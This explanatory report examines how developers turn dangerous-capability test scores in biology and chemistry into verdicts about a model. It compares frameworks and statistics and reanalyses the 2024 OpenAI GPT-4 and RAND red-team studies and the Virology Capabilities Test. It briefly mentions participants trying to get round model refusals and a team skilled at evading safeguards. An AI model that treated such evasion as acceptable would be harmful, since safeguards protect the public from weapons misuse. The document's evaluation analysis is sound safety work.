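# How different baselines, definitions and thresholds lead to opposite verdicts on dangerous AI capabilities

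## How a test result becomes a capability verdict

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, or could cause it without human direction. Developers and outside institutes run these tests on new models, mostly for biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and the automation of AI research. Some tests are sets of questions that the model answers alone. In others, specialists work with the model and judge how useful its advice would be to an attacker. Uplift studies are slower and more expensive. Researchers give one group of people the model and another group only ordinary tools such as a web browser, set both the same task, and compare the results. Uplift is how much having the model improves what a person can do.

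Each test produces a score, but the public usually hears a capability verdict, which is a published judgment that the model has reached a stated level of dangerous capability, that it has not, or that the developer cannot rule it out. Getting from the score to the verdict requires a series of choices, most of which are not about the model. People who accept every figure in a test report can still reach opposite verdicts by making those choices differently.

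### What a safety framework does with a score

The levels come from safety frameworks, the policies in which developers describe how they will manage severe risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, count twelve companies that published a framework after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024. Anthropic describes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a certain level of capability (the threshold), for example in biology that could help someone make weapons, the company brings in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model.

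OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the steps between a test result and a verdict. Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs automated tests on it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance to signal that the model may have reached a given capability level. Staff compile the results for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The committee can find that the model has reached that level, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. It then makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which decides.

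The indicative thresholds alone do not determine the verdict. OpenAI's determination also "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and the company has published no formula for combining the tests. A decision rule, in the strict sense, is a stated procedure that an outsider could apply to the same scores to reach the same verdict. Nobody outside OpenAI can do that with a holistic judgment. The industry regards this reliance on judgment as normal, and it may be unavoidable, since no single biology test is conclusive.

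A model at OpenAI's High level needs strong safeguards before release. At the Critical level it also needs them during development, and the guideline is to halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards.

The scale of harm at issue also varies. In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses from a single incident.

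### The actor, the comparison and the task

Nobody can say whether a model is dangerous without first specifying who would use it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height, and an actor's money, skill, equipment and materials to a ladder towards it. A model adds rungs to the ladder. A state laboratory already has most of the ladder, so a few more rungs may take it through the gate, while the same rungs may leave a novice far below.

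The verdict also depends on the comparison baseline, meaning what the person is assumed to have without the model. This could be the internet, the tools of some earlier year, or other AI models. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest developers, gives the case for each. If the baseline is today's tools, it rises every year as public resources improve, so each new model can look like a small step even while the absolute ability of a person with a chatbot climbs. Fixing the baseline at one year prevents this, but it may be too rigid to stay useful as the world changes. A fixed year is also awkward to test, because researchers in 2026 cannot easily give a control group the internet of 2021, and some participants may use an AI model on the side against instructions.

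Leading organisations also use the word "uplift" differently, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). RAND, a research institute, uses it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute uses it for gains by bad actors carrying out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's own score from one version to the next.

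When a model takes a test alone, its score is compared with a human baseline, which is the score a chosen group of people gets on the same test. CSIS reports, for example, that frontier models have exceeded expert baselines on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. How impressive that is depends on which experts took the test, whether the questions fell within their specialty, and whether they could look things up or use an AI model. A high score relative to experts also provides little direct evidence of uplift, because the test doesn't include novices trying to use the model's answers.

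The outcome a study measures matters at least as much. CSIS cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. It also cites a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, using models from mid-2025, which found no significant effect on completing a multi-stage task. The two results are compatible because the first study measured written plans and the second measured physical work. But they can support opposite verdicts, depending on whether someone treats a good plan as the dangerous step or thinks the bench work is the hard part.

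### Four developers' biological and chemical thresholds

A framework's threshold wording settles some of these choices in advance and leaves others open. The table shows the level closest to "helping a non-expert make a known weapon" for four developers. OpenAI's wording comes from its own framework, Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's from quotations in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), and Amazon's from the Frontier Model Forum, which recorded it as it stood in May 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

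| Developer and level | Actor | Compared with | Size of uplift | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | "Novice": "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021" | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Creating known biological or chemical threats |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (version 3.2, April 2026) | People "with basic technical backgrounds" | Not stated in the threshold | "Significantly help" | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
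| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 (September 2025) | "low to medium resourced actors" | Not stated in the threshold | Enough for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Harm in "reference scenarios" |
| Amazon (May 2025) | "non-subject matter expert" | "other publicly available research or tools" | "material uplift" | To "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" |

The policies use similar terms for the people a model might help, but define them differently. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy gave "undergraduate STEM degrees" as its example of a basic technical background, while Microsoft gives "STEM education" as its example of a medium-skilled actor. The same biology graduate therefore has a basic background under one policy and is medium-skilled under the other. Amazon's non-expert could be a good physicist or someone with no scientific training. Google DeepMind's threshold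 mentions only the actor's resources, not their expertise.

The baselines differ more sharply. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT, so none of today's chatbots count as part of what the novice already has. Amazon compares it with whatever else is public, which in 2026 plausibly includes capable models that anyone can download. The same data could therefore put a model above OpenAI's threshold and below Amazon's, if it gives "meaningful" help over the tools of 2021 but very little over its free competitors. Anthropic also used to have a fixed baseline year. In May 2025, its threshold was defined relative to the online resources of 2023, for attackers with funding and up to one year to spend. The CB-1 sentence includes no such comparison.

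No developer in the table gives a number for how much uplift is enough. The words "significant", "meaningful" and "material" leave the developer to decide case by case, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, points out that OpenAI's High level could mean enabling 0.01% of novices to create a weapon or 100% of them. Stelling and colleagues found this weakness in all twelve frameworks they scored against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

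A model can fit the wording of a threshold and still be judged not to pass it, as happened with Anthropic's upper threshold, CB-2. In version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, CB-2 concerned significant help to threat actors, such as expert teams with moderate resources, towards weapons more destructive than any past catastrophe. Anthropic discussed this wording in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the document that developers publish with a model's test results. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic wrote that the wording, taken "at face value", fitted Opus 4.7 and "many models already", but concluded that the model did not pass because so literal a reading missed the risk that the policy was about. That may well be the right call on the substance, but an outsider could not have worked out the verdict from the text alone. Anthropic (2026) has since revised the threshold, in version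 3.3 of 26 May 2026, "to better track the threat model of concern".

OpenAI's wording is also due to be replaced, though it was still in use after the company announced the rewrite. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats the comparison with 2021, and on publishing it in May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August the company said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported the same on 18 August. But in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI still judges its newest model under the existing framework and links to the 2025 update.

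### Marginal risk

Some developers also consider marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond that of models others have already released. The argument for counting it is that withholding a model protects nobody if an equally capable one is already free to download. The argument against is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively. OpenAI allows itself to adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that a competitor has released a High or Critical system without comparable protection, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, OpenAI publicly acknowledges it, and its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's. This provision doesn't affect the capability verdict, but marginal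 risk does change the verdict when it is part of the threshold itself, as it can be under Amazon's wording.

### One result, three verdicts

An invented example shows how the choice of statistic and cut-off affects the verdict. Researchers recruit 200 people and give half of them internet access and the other half internet access plus a model. The task is completed by 10% of those without the model and 25% of those with it.

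If the score is 25% with the model and 10% without it, the uplift ratio (the first score divided by the second) is 2.5 and the difference is 15 percentage points. Both figures are correct, but they can leave very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 2.5% has the same ratio but a difference of only 1.5 points. If 1,000 people made the attempt, the larger rise would mean 150 extra successes and the smaller one 15. A third statistic, the odds ratio, compares successes per failure and is 3 in the first example (25/75 divided by 10/90). When a headline reports "4.7 times the odds", the success rate rose by a factor of less than 4.7.

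Some of the gap might also be due to chance, if luckier or more talented people happened to land in the group with the model. Researchers can use three ideas from statistics to account for this.

- The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the model in fact made no difference. Here it is about 0.005. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. It is not the probability that the model is harmless.
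- The confidence interval is a range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. The 95% interval here runs from about 5 to 25 points. (Researchers who always used this method would capture the true value about 95 times in 100.)
- Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For a true rise from 10% to 25%, this trial has power of about 80%.

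If the trial had only 40 people in each group, with four successes in one and ten in the other, the percentages, ratio and difference would stay the same. But the p-value would rise to about 0.08, and the interval would widen to roughly minus 1 to plus 31 points. The result would no longer be statistically significant, and a careless writer would report that the model had no effect. In fact, the trial would be too small. Its power would be only about 40%, so it would be more likely than not to miss an effect of this size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists low power and the over-reading of marginal results among the main threats to such studies. It recommends reporting effect sizes with intervals and using a stricter cut-off of 0.005 for new causal claims. The trial of 200 people would only just meet or just miss that cut-off, depending on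 the exact test.

Go back to the 200 people and suppose that three developers have the result in front of them.

Developers who agree on a test result can still reach different verdicts. One whose rule is "the model at least doubles the success rate" finds that the rate rose by a factor of 2.5 and declares the threshold reached. Another requires a gain of at least 20 percentage points, finds a gain of 15, and declares the threshold not reached. A third, more cautious developer also uses a 20-point threshold but treats the model as over it unless the whole confidence interval lies below 20. The interval goes up to 25, so this developer cannot rule out that the threshold has been reached and applies the safeguards. The first developer's rule ignores chance. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.3 to 4.9, so a developer who wanted firm evidence of doubling would not have it.

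Ratios also have a ceiling that depends only on the control group's score, because nobody can score above 100%. If the control group scores 25%, the largest possible ratio is 100 divided by 25, or 4, so a rule that demands a fivefold improvement can never be met, even by a model that makes every participant succeed. At a control score of 10% the ceiling is 10, and at 50% it is 2. The ceiling applies to any result stated as a multiplier, such as those Anthropic has reported from its weapons-planning trials. If the control group uses current public tools, its score rises as those tools improve, which lowers the ceiling. A fixed multiplier then gets harder to reach just as more people become able to do the dangerous task.

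### Who has to prove what

Ruling in a threshold means showing that the model has reached it, and ruling it out means showing that the model has not. Evidence often shows neither, and then the verdict depends on which side carries the burden of proof.

Recent verdicts mostly fall into this gap, and Anterola and colleagues collect several. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met the High biological threshold, but treated the model as High. In May 2025, Anthropic declared provisionally, as a precaution, that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the lower chemical and biological threshold. A year later it still found it "hard to be confident" whether a model passes that threshold. Google DeepMind, by contrast, concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach its CBRN level. OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to saying that they could not rule out the capability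 than that they had found it.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. On 1 September, after further evaluations, it said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold.

OpenAI notes that certain evaluations help rule out a capability threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it. A written quiz on laboratory technique is one example. A model that fails it is unlikely to be able to talk a novice through the work, but one that passes might still be a poor guide at the bench. As models get better at quizzes, developers therefore lose an easy way to rule the threshold out, without gaining evidence that it has been reached. The verdict then depends mostly on what they assume by default. If they assume the model is dangerous, they will impose restrictions that affect legitimate biologists, possibly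 for no benefit, but if they wait for proof, they may learn of the danger only through an attack.

### When the quarrel is about the data

Some disputes over a verdict are about the score itself rather than how to interpret it. One side may think the score is wrong, or that it reflects something other than the model in question.

Verdicts often differ because evaluators set up their tests differently. A model's performance depends on its instructions, its tools, the time it gets and the skill of the person using it. OpenAI aims to test with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best available supporting software, since a determined attacker would look for the same advantages. Even so, it regards any one-off test as a lower bound on what the model can do. A critic who says that an evaluator used a weak set-up is claiming that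 the true score is higher, and someone has to run the test again to settle that, because changing the threshold or baseline would leave the score the same.

Model versions cause a similar problem. A developer may update a model halfway through a study, or publish results without saying exactly which version the participants used. Trials are also slow, so newer models may be available by the time the results are. The laboratory trial that CSIS cites used models from mid-2025, and its result can be sound for those models without showing how much a 2026 model would help the same novices. Without that measurement, people who disagree about the newer model are making different guesses.

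Two sides disagree about the data if a better-run test on the right model would resolve their dispute. If they would accept any result but still disagree about what it means, the dispute is about the actor, the comparison, the outcome, the statistic, the cut-off or the burden of proof, and more testing will not help until they settle which.

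## The 2024 GPT-4 study: two readings of one set of scores

In January 2024 OpenAI published an experiment with 100 people, which it believed was the largest study so far of whether a chatbot helps people find information about biological weapons. The experiment tested GPT-4, then the company's flagship model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", too small to be conclusive. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the same charts should leave readers "more worried than comforted". He accepted the experiment itself as a reasonable start but objected to how OpenAI handled the scores.

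### How OpenAI ran the study

Fifty of the participants were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience. The other fifty were "student-level", meaning they had taken at least one university course in biology. Within each group, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet and GPT-4. Those without GPT-4 faced disqualification if they used any generative AI, including the AI features in search engines. They therefore had roughly the pre-ChatGPT tools that OpenAI later used as the baseline in its High threshold.

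OpenAI divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Biosecurity specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific wrote one task for each stage. Each task involved a different biological agent, so that no participant would learn the whole route to a particular weapon. Participants wrote their answers in a supervised session of up to five hours, and typically took about three.

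An outside expert then graded the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used the model, and a second expert checked the grades. Accuracy measured whether an answer contained all the key steps, and completeness measured whether it contained the practical details needed to carry them out. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for more advanced ones, because in practice the work would already have failed.

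With GPT-4, mean accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, but OpenAI was wary of those figures because language models write at length, whereas someone searching the web may find a detail and not write it down. GPT-4 did not make people faster or their answers more inventive.

Experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while students used the ordinary version, which sometimes refused. A simple text search found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts', and some students spent a good deal of time trying to get round them. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap between 0.88 and 0.25 was due to expertise and how much to refusals. The students were also unusually experienced for students, with a median age of 25. Both points matter in hindsight because OpenAI's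 High threshold is about novices, and the study's only figure for anything like a novice comes from a model with its safeguards on.

### Fifty comparisons or one

OpenAI reported that none of the gains was statistically significant. For overall accuracy, that depended on a correction for multiple comparisons.

If a model makes no difference and researchers test it once with the usual cut-off of p below 0.05, they have a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, and with fifty it is about 92%. The Bonferroni correction, which OpenAI used, divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so with ten tests each one needs a p-value below 0.005. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it makes the study more likely to miss real effects.

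OpenAI made 50 comparisons between people with and without the model, covering five measures, five tasks and two groups. Correcting for all of them would lower the cut-off for statistical significance to 0.001, which only a very large effect could meet with 25 people on each side of a comparison.

OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its write-up that if it had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not needed the correction, "this difference would be statistically significant". It gave no p-value, and the footnote doesn't make clear whether it refers to experts, students or both. Still, that one change would make a non-significant result significant on the same scores.

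Medical researchers usually settle this before a trial starts by naming a primary endpoint, the single outcome that serves as the main test. OpenAI did not report naming one. Marcus argued that the main question was obvious anyway, since the whole study was about whether a language model makes people more accurate. In his view, the Bonferroni correction is for "fishing expeditions", in which a scientist makes many unrelated comparisons and reports the one that worked.

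Marcus's argument is stronger. OpenAI wrote in the same document that false negatives may be far more harmful than false positives in tests of dangerous capabilities, but then applied a correction that produces more false negatives. In OpenAI's defence, it measured five outcomes, and a critic who chooses accuracy after seeing the charts already knows that accuracy went up. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement and so make it easier to call a gain significant.

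A statistically significant result would mean that GPT-4 probably raised scores, but it wouldn't show that a rise of 0.88 is dangerous. Marcus calls the rise "a lot" and OpenAI calls it mild, but neither can convert points on this scale into someone's chance of building a weapon. OpenAI admitted this, and listed how large an effect would matter as a gap in the research.

OpenAI observed that on two of the five stages, magnification and formulation, GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet. A developer whose threshold was "a student with the model does as well as an unaided expert" could have reached a much more alarming verdict, that GPT-4 had met the threshold on those two stages.

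### Four experts against one

A rise in the average might come from many weak answers getting slightly better, which would be fairly harmless, or from a few people getting nearly everything right. OpenAI therefore also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 on each task. In principle, only a 10 meant the participant had the step right, but OpenAI treated 8 as the point of increased concern. On almost every task, more people scored at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it. OpenAI tested the differences with Barnard's exact test, which suits small counts, and none was statistically significant.

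Marcus focused on the formulation line of that table, where 4 of the 25 experts with GPT-4 (16%) reached the mark, against 1 of the 25 without it (4%), an uplift ratio of 4. He wrote that on one interpretation experts were four times more likely to succeed at formulation with the model, though "succeed" overstates what it means to score 8 on a written answer. He found it "shocking" that neither OpenAI nor the press had noticed.

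Fisher's exact test, a close relative of Barnard's, shows that these scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 helped. Five experts reached the mark. If GPT-4 made no difference, the same five would have reached it anyway, and the chance that random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group is about 0.17. Counting equally lopsided splits in the other direction, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time.

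The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly minus 6 to plus 31 percentage points. If one more expert without the model had scored an 8, the ratio would have fallen from 4 to 2. With one success in the control group, seven experts with GPT-4 would have needed to reach that mark for the two-sided p-value to fall below 0.05.

Suppose the fourfold effect is real, and GPT-4 raises the share of experts who reach the mark from 4% to 16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need between 97 and 113 people on each side, depending on the formula. OpenAI had 50 experts in total, when it needed at least 194. With 25 on each side, the study's power was about 11%, so it would miss an effect of this size almost nine times out of ten. Correcting for ten comparisons (five stages in two groups) would raise the requirement to between 165 and 180 people on each side.

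### How far each reading holds up

Much of the coverage treated the lack of statistical significance as good news. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the study had found GPT-4 "no more risky than online search". A forum post, *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs on viability*, acknowledged that the study was too small to detect small effects but said it still showed that models had no strong effect. Its author later added a note about Marcus's objection. Anders (2024), in *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, stayed closer to OpenAI's own words.

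The first two readings are stronger than the data support. A study with an 11% chance of detecting a fourfold increase can't rule one out, and the formulation result is compatible with a rise of 31 points. OpenAI wrote that the research version "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats", and never claimed that GPT-4 had no effect.

The fourfold figure has its own problem because Marcus picked formulation after seeing the results for all the stages. If GPT-4 had no effect, and the five expert tasks were independent and about equally hard, the chance that at least one of them would show a gap this lopsided in the model's favour is about 60%. His ratio also depends on the 8-point mark, even though he calls it arbitrary and complains that such cut-offs throw away information.

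Marcus makes a better argument in the same post. Among experts, the model group did better on all five tasks, which he compares to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. This overstates the evidence somewhat, because the same 50 people did every task. If the stronger biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, all five results would favor that group. Testing each person's total score avoids this problem by counting each person only once. OpenAI described roughly this test in its footnote and said the result would have been significant, which is the best evidence Marcus has.

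The unrestricted GPT-4 probably helped biologists write somewhat more accurate answers. Whether it helped more of them reach a worrying score is unknown, and nobody in the study did laboratory work. Marcus asked for a repeat with more experts and a single test registered in advance, which would have been a proper check on whether GPT-4 improved accuracy.

### RAND's red-team study

A week or so earlier, RAND had published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), which many people also took as evidence of no effect. In the study, 15 teams, or "cells", mostly of three researchers, played the part of attackers, an exercise known as red-teaming. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for a biological attack in one of four scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models from summer 2023. Eight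 specialists in biology and security scored the plans on a 9-point scale.

The RAND study's main comparison covered 12 of the 15 cells, eight with a model and four without. Plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, with a p-value of 0.64. Mouton and colleagues calculated that a study of this size could detect a difference of about one point, and that detecting 0.22 would take ten times as many cells. Their figures imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. OpenAI's scale measures something different, but the gain it measured in experts was about the same share of its scale as 0.8 points is of RAND's. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, even though average scores with a model were lower in RAND's study and higher in OpenAI's.

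With so few cells, the make-up of each one mattered a lot. One of the four internet-only cells spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and got the lowest score of the four. The "black cell", added late, consisted of people skilled at getting round a model's safeguards. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that its score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. Mouton and colleagues read the chat logs and attributed the score to the cell's diligent reading of scientific papers, although it looks like evidence of uplift from an unrestricted model. The cell's plan also skipped the group discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

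In this study too, one of the two models refused so many questions that its users mostly went back to Google. The two teams closest to novices, with little knowledge of biology or language models, scored badly. RAND ran no matching team without a model, so it is impossible to tell from their scores whether the model helped.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what the models of summer 2023 could assist with. The p-value cannot support that conclusion, but the absolute scores give it better support, since none of the 15 plans reached the range the judges called satisfactory, with or without a model. The study is therefore better evidence about whether anyone produced a workable plan than about whether the models helped. However, the researchers warned that the exercise may have been too artificial for anyone to produce a good plan, and that their results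 "could not disprove the existence of risk".

### OpenAI's verdicts by 2025

For GPT-4o, released later in 2024, OpenAI again tested experts and novices on similar questions and rated the biological risk Low. The rating rose to Medium with o1-preview that September. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (June 2025) warned that upcoming models would probably reach High, although o3, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was still below that level.

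The change came on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat the agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5 soon afterwards.

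The test results were mixed. OpenAI still asked questions about the same five stages, but now the model answered alone and another model graded its answers. ChatGPT agent did no better than its predecessors at troubleshooting virology experiments, and on a test of faulty laboratory protocols it scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and others who already had laboratory experience, but also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

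None of these evaluations compared people who had the model with people who did not, so they could not have supported a High rating under the standard OpenAI applied to GPT-4, a significant difference between two such groups. In 2025, OpenAI added up small gains that its 2024 statistics had made harder to count. It argued that each model had improved a little on the last, that earlier models were already "on the cusp", and that gains which look minor one at a time can together carry a model over the threshold.

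The burden of proof had also shifted. In a public post quoted by Fortune (2025), a member of OpenAI's staff wrote that the company couldn't say for sure whether the model would enable a novice, but that releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The High threshold covers only novices, but for ChatGPT agent OpenAI also prepared for the risk that a model might help experts, who had the larger gain in 2024, make known weapons.

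RAND researchers Brent and McKelvey (2025) similarly argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments had relied too heavily on the idea that weapons work requires hands-on knowledge that nobody can put into words. OpenAI had already said in June 2025 that it was investing in laboratory studies in which novices would attempt harmless versions of the work.

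## The Virology Capabilities Test: which experts count as the human baseline

Unlike the OpenAI and RAND studies, many biology tests have the model answer questions on its own. The best-known is the Virology Capabilities Test, or VCT, from SecureBio, a non-profit based in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It has 322 questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each one describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what caused the problem or what to do next.

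SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports the test's best-known result, that virologists averaged 22.1% on questions from their own fields while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Hindustan Times' May 2026 report *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* says results like these influenced developers' decisions to add safeguards. People disagree about whom the 22.1% represents and whether a comparison with experts is relevant to a threshold about novices, though few dispute either score.

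### Who the experts were and how they were scored

SecureBio asked 68 virologists to write questions from problems they had met in their own laboratories. Each virologist needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then gave the questions to non-experts with a web browser and threw out any they could answer. Of more than 500 questions, 322 remained.

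About three dozen virologists then took portions of the test as the human baseline. Hindustan Times calls them "leading experts", which may overstate their expertise if they met the same one-year requirement as the question writers. But the baseline is demanding in another respect, because SecureBio gave each person only questions in the areas they had named as their own. A virologist picked at random and given the whole test would probably have scored lower.

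The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything they found helpful except AI models and colleagues. The ban on colleagues means the baseline measures virologists without help they normally use. SecureBio's own description of laboratory life includes a doctoral student taking pictures of failed experiments from one colleague to the next.

All-or-nothing scoring also lowers the scores. Each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and the person or model has to identify all the true ones. Any mistake means a zero for that question. If mistakes are independent, a virologist who judges each statement correctly 80% of the time would get a four-statement question right 41% of the time and a ten-statement question right 11% of the time. If every question also had six statements, the experts' 22.1% would correspond to judging about 78% of statements correctly and o3's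 43.8% to about 87%, so a nine-point difference in accuracy per statement would roughly double the score.

Scoring this way is defensible, since one wrong step can ruin an experiment. But the 22.1% score doesn't mean that virologists are wrong about four-fifths of their work.

The answer key also complicates the comparison, because each answer represents the consensus of a few virologists. A specialist who disagrees with them loses the mark even if she is right. SecureBio interprets the results as showing that individual experts are worse than it expected at identifying the expert consensus, and that models are surprisingly good at it because they have learned from what many experts have written. It also found a few cases where models' answers consistently differed from the key, and wondered how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard.

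### The average expert, the best expert and the team

If the baseline is the median virologist, models passed it early. SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first to do so. A month before that release, OpenAI had reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. eWeek also lists DeepSeek-R1, which anyone can download, at 38.6%, but that model cannot read images, so its score presumably covers only the 101 text questions.

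Scores on the VCT's text-only questions followed the same trend. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025, running each ten times. The top text-only score rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as the virologists. By May 2026, the latest models were scoring 55% to 61% on the VCT, according to Hindustan Times.

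Comparing o3 with the best expert instead of the average gives a different result. SecureBio reported that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to each of them. If there were exactly 36 virologists, o3 beat 34, and two did at least as well. In April 2025, a developer whose threshold was "better than any human expert we tested" could have declared o3 below it, while one that used the average expert score would have said o3 had scored twice the threshold.

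Virologists usually work in groups, so a team may be the fairest comparison. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio $37,000 to measure how a group of experts working together performs on the VCT. According to its grant page, *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025), comparing models with a group rather than with individuals working alone helps put the models' capabilities in context.

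o3 passed this comparison as well. It matched the best of five teams of virologists, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. It is odd that o3 could match the best team in April 2025 without beating the best individuals. Luck may explain some of this. Each virologist answered only part of the test, and the highest of 36 noisy scores is likely to flatter the person who got it. With five teams there are fewer chances for a lucky extreme.

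A year later, Hindustan Times described the latest models' scores of 55% to 61% as "on a par" with teams of top virologists. This is hard to reconcile with o3, which scored 43.8% on the whole test, having already matched the best team. The teams may have faced an easier selection of questions, in which case the percentages are not comparable.

The choice of a team baseline affected risk forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%, and 1.5% if AI had matched the top team on the VCT. Most participants did not expect AI to do so until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio then found that o3 already had.

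Someone who expects a milestone after 2030, and is asked to suppose that it arrives in early 2026, will imagine AI in general moving much faster than they thought. Part of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% reflects that faster progress rather than the troubleshooting skill itself, so the rise doesn't mean that o3 made an epidemic five times as likely. Still, the forecasters had picked this milestone as meaningful before they knew the result. If the question had used the median virologist instead, the condition would have been true since February 2024.

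### ProtocolQA and the same model on three tests

OpenAI uses a test called ProtocolQA, in which the model must say how to fix an error introduced into a published laboratory protocol. The expert score is 79% on the original multiple-choice test and 54% on OpenAI's version, which requires a written answer. One 2026 model scored 43.8% on OpenAI's version, about ten points below the expert score. The same score on the VCT put o3 ahead of 94% of virologists.

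OpenAI's 54% baseline is stricter because it is the consensus score of its experts, and a group's consensus usually scores higher than its typical member. A model that scores 43.8% could therefore fall below this baseline and still outperform many of the individual experts. The same model might be below OpenAI's expert baseline but not below SecureBio's.

A single model can also score above experts on one test and below them on another, as did OpenAI's o4-mini, a smaller model released alongside o3. The VCT score below comes from eWeek and the others from Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

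| Test | What the model has to do | o4-mini | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | Identify every true statement about a failed virology experiment | 37.0% | 22.1% |
| BioLP-Bench | Find the planted error that would make a protocol fail | 45.1% | 38.4% |
| ProtocolQA, multiple-choice | Choose the fix for a faulty protocol | 64.8% | 79.0% |

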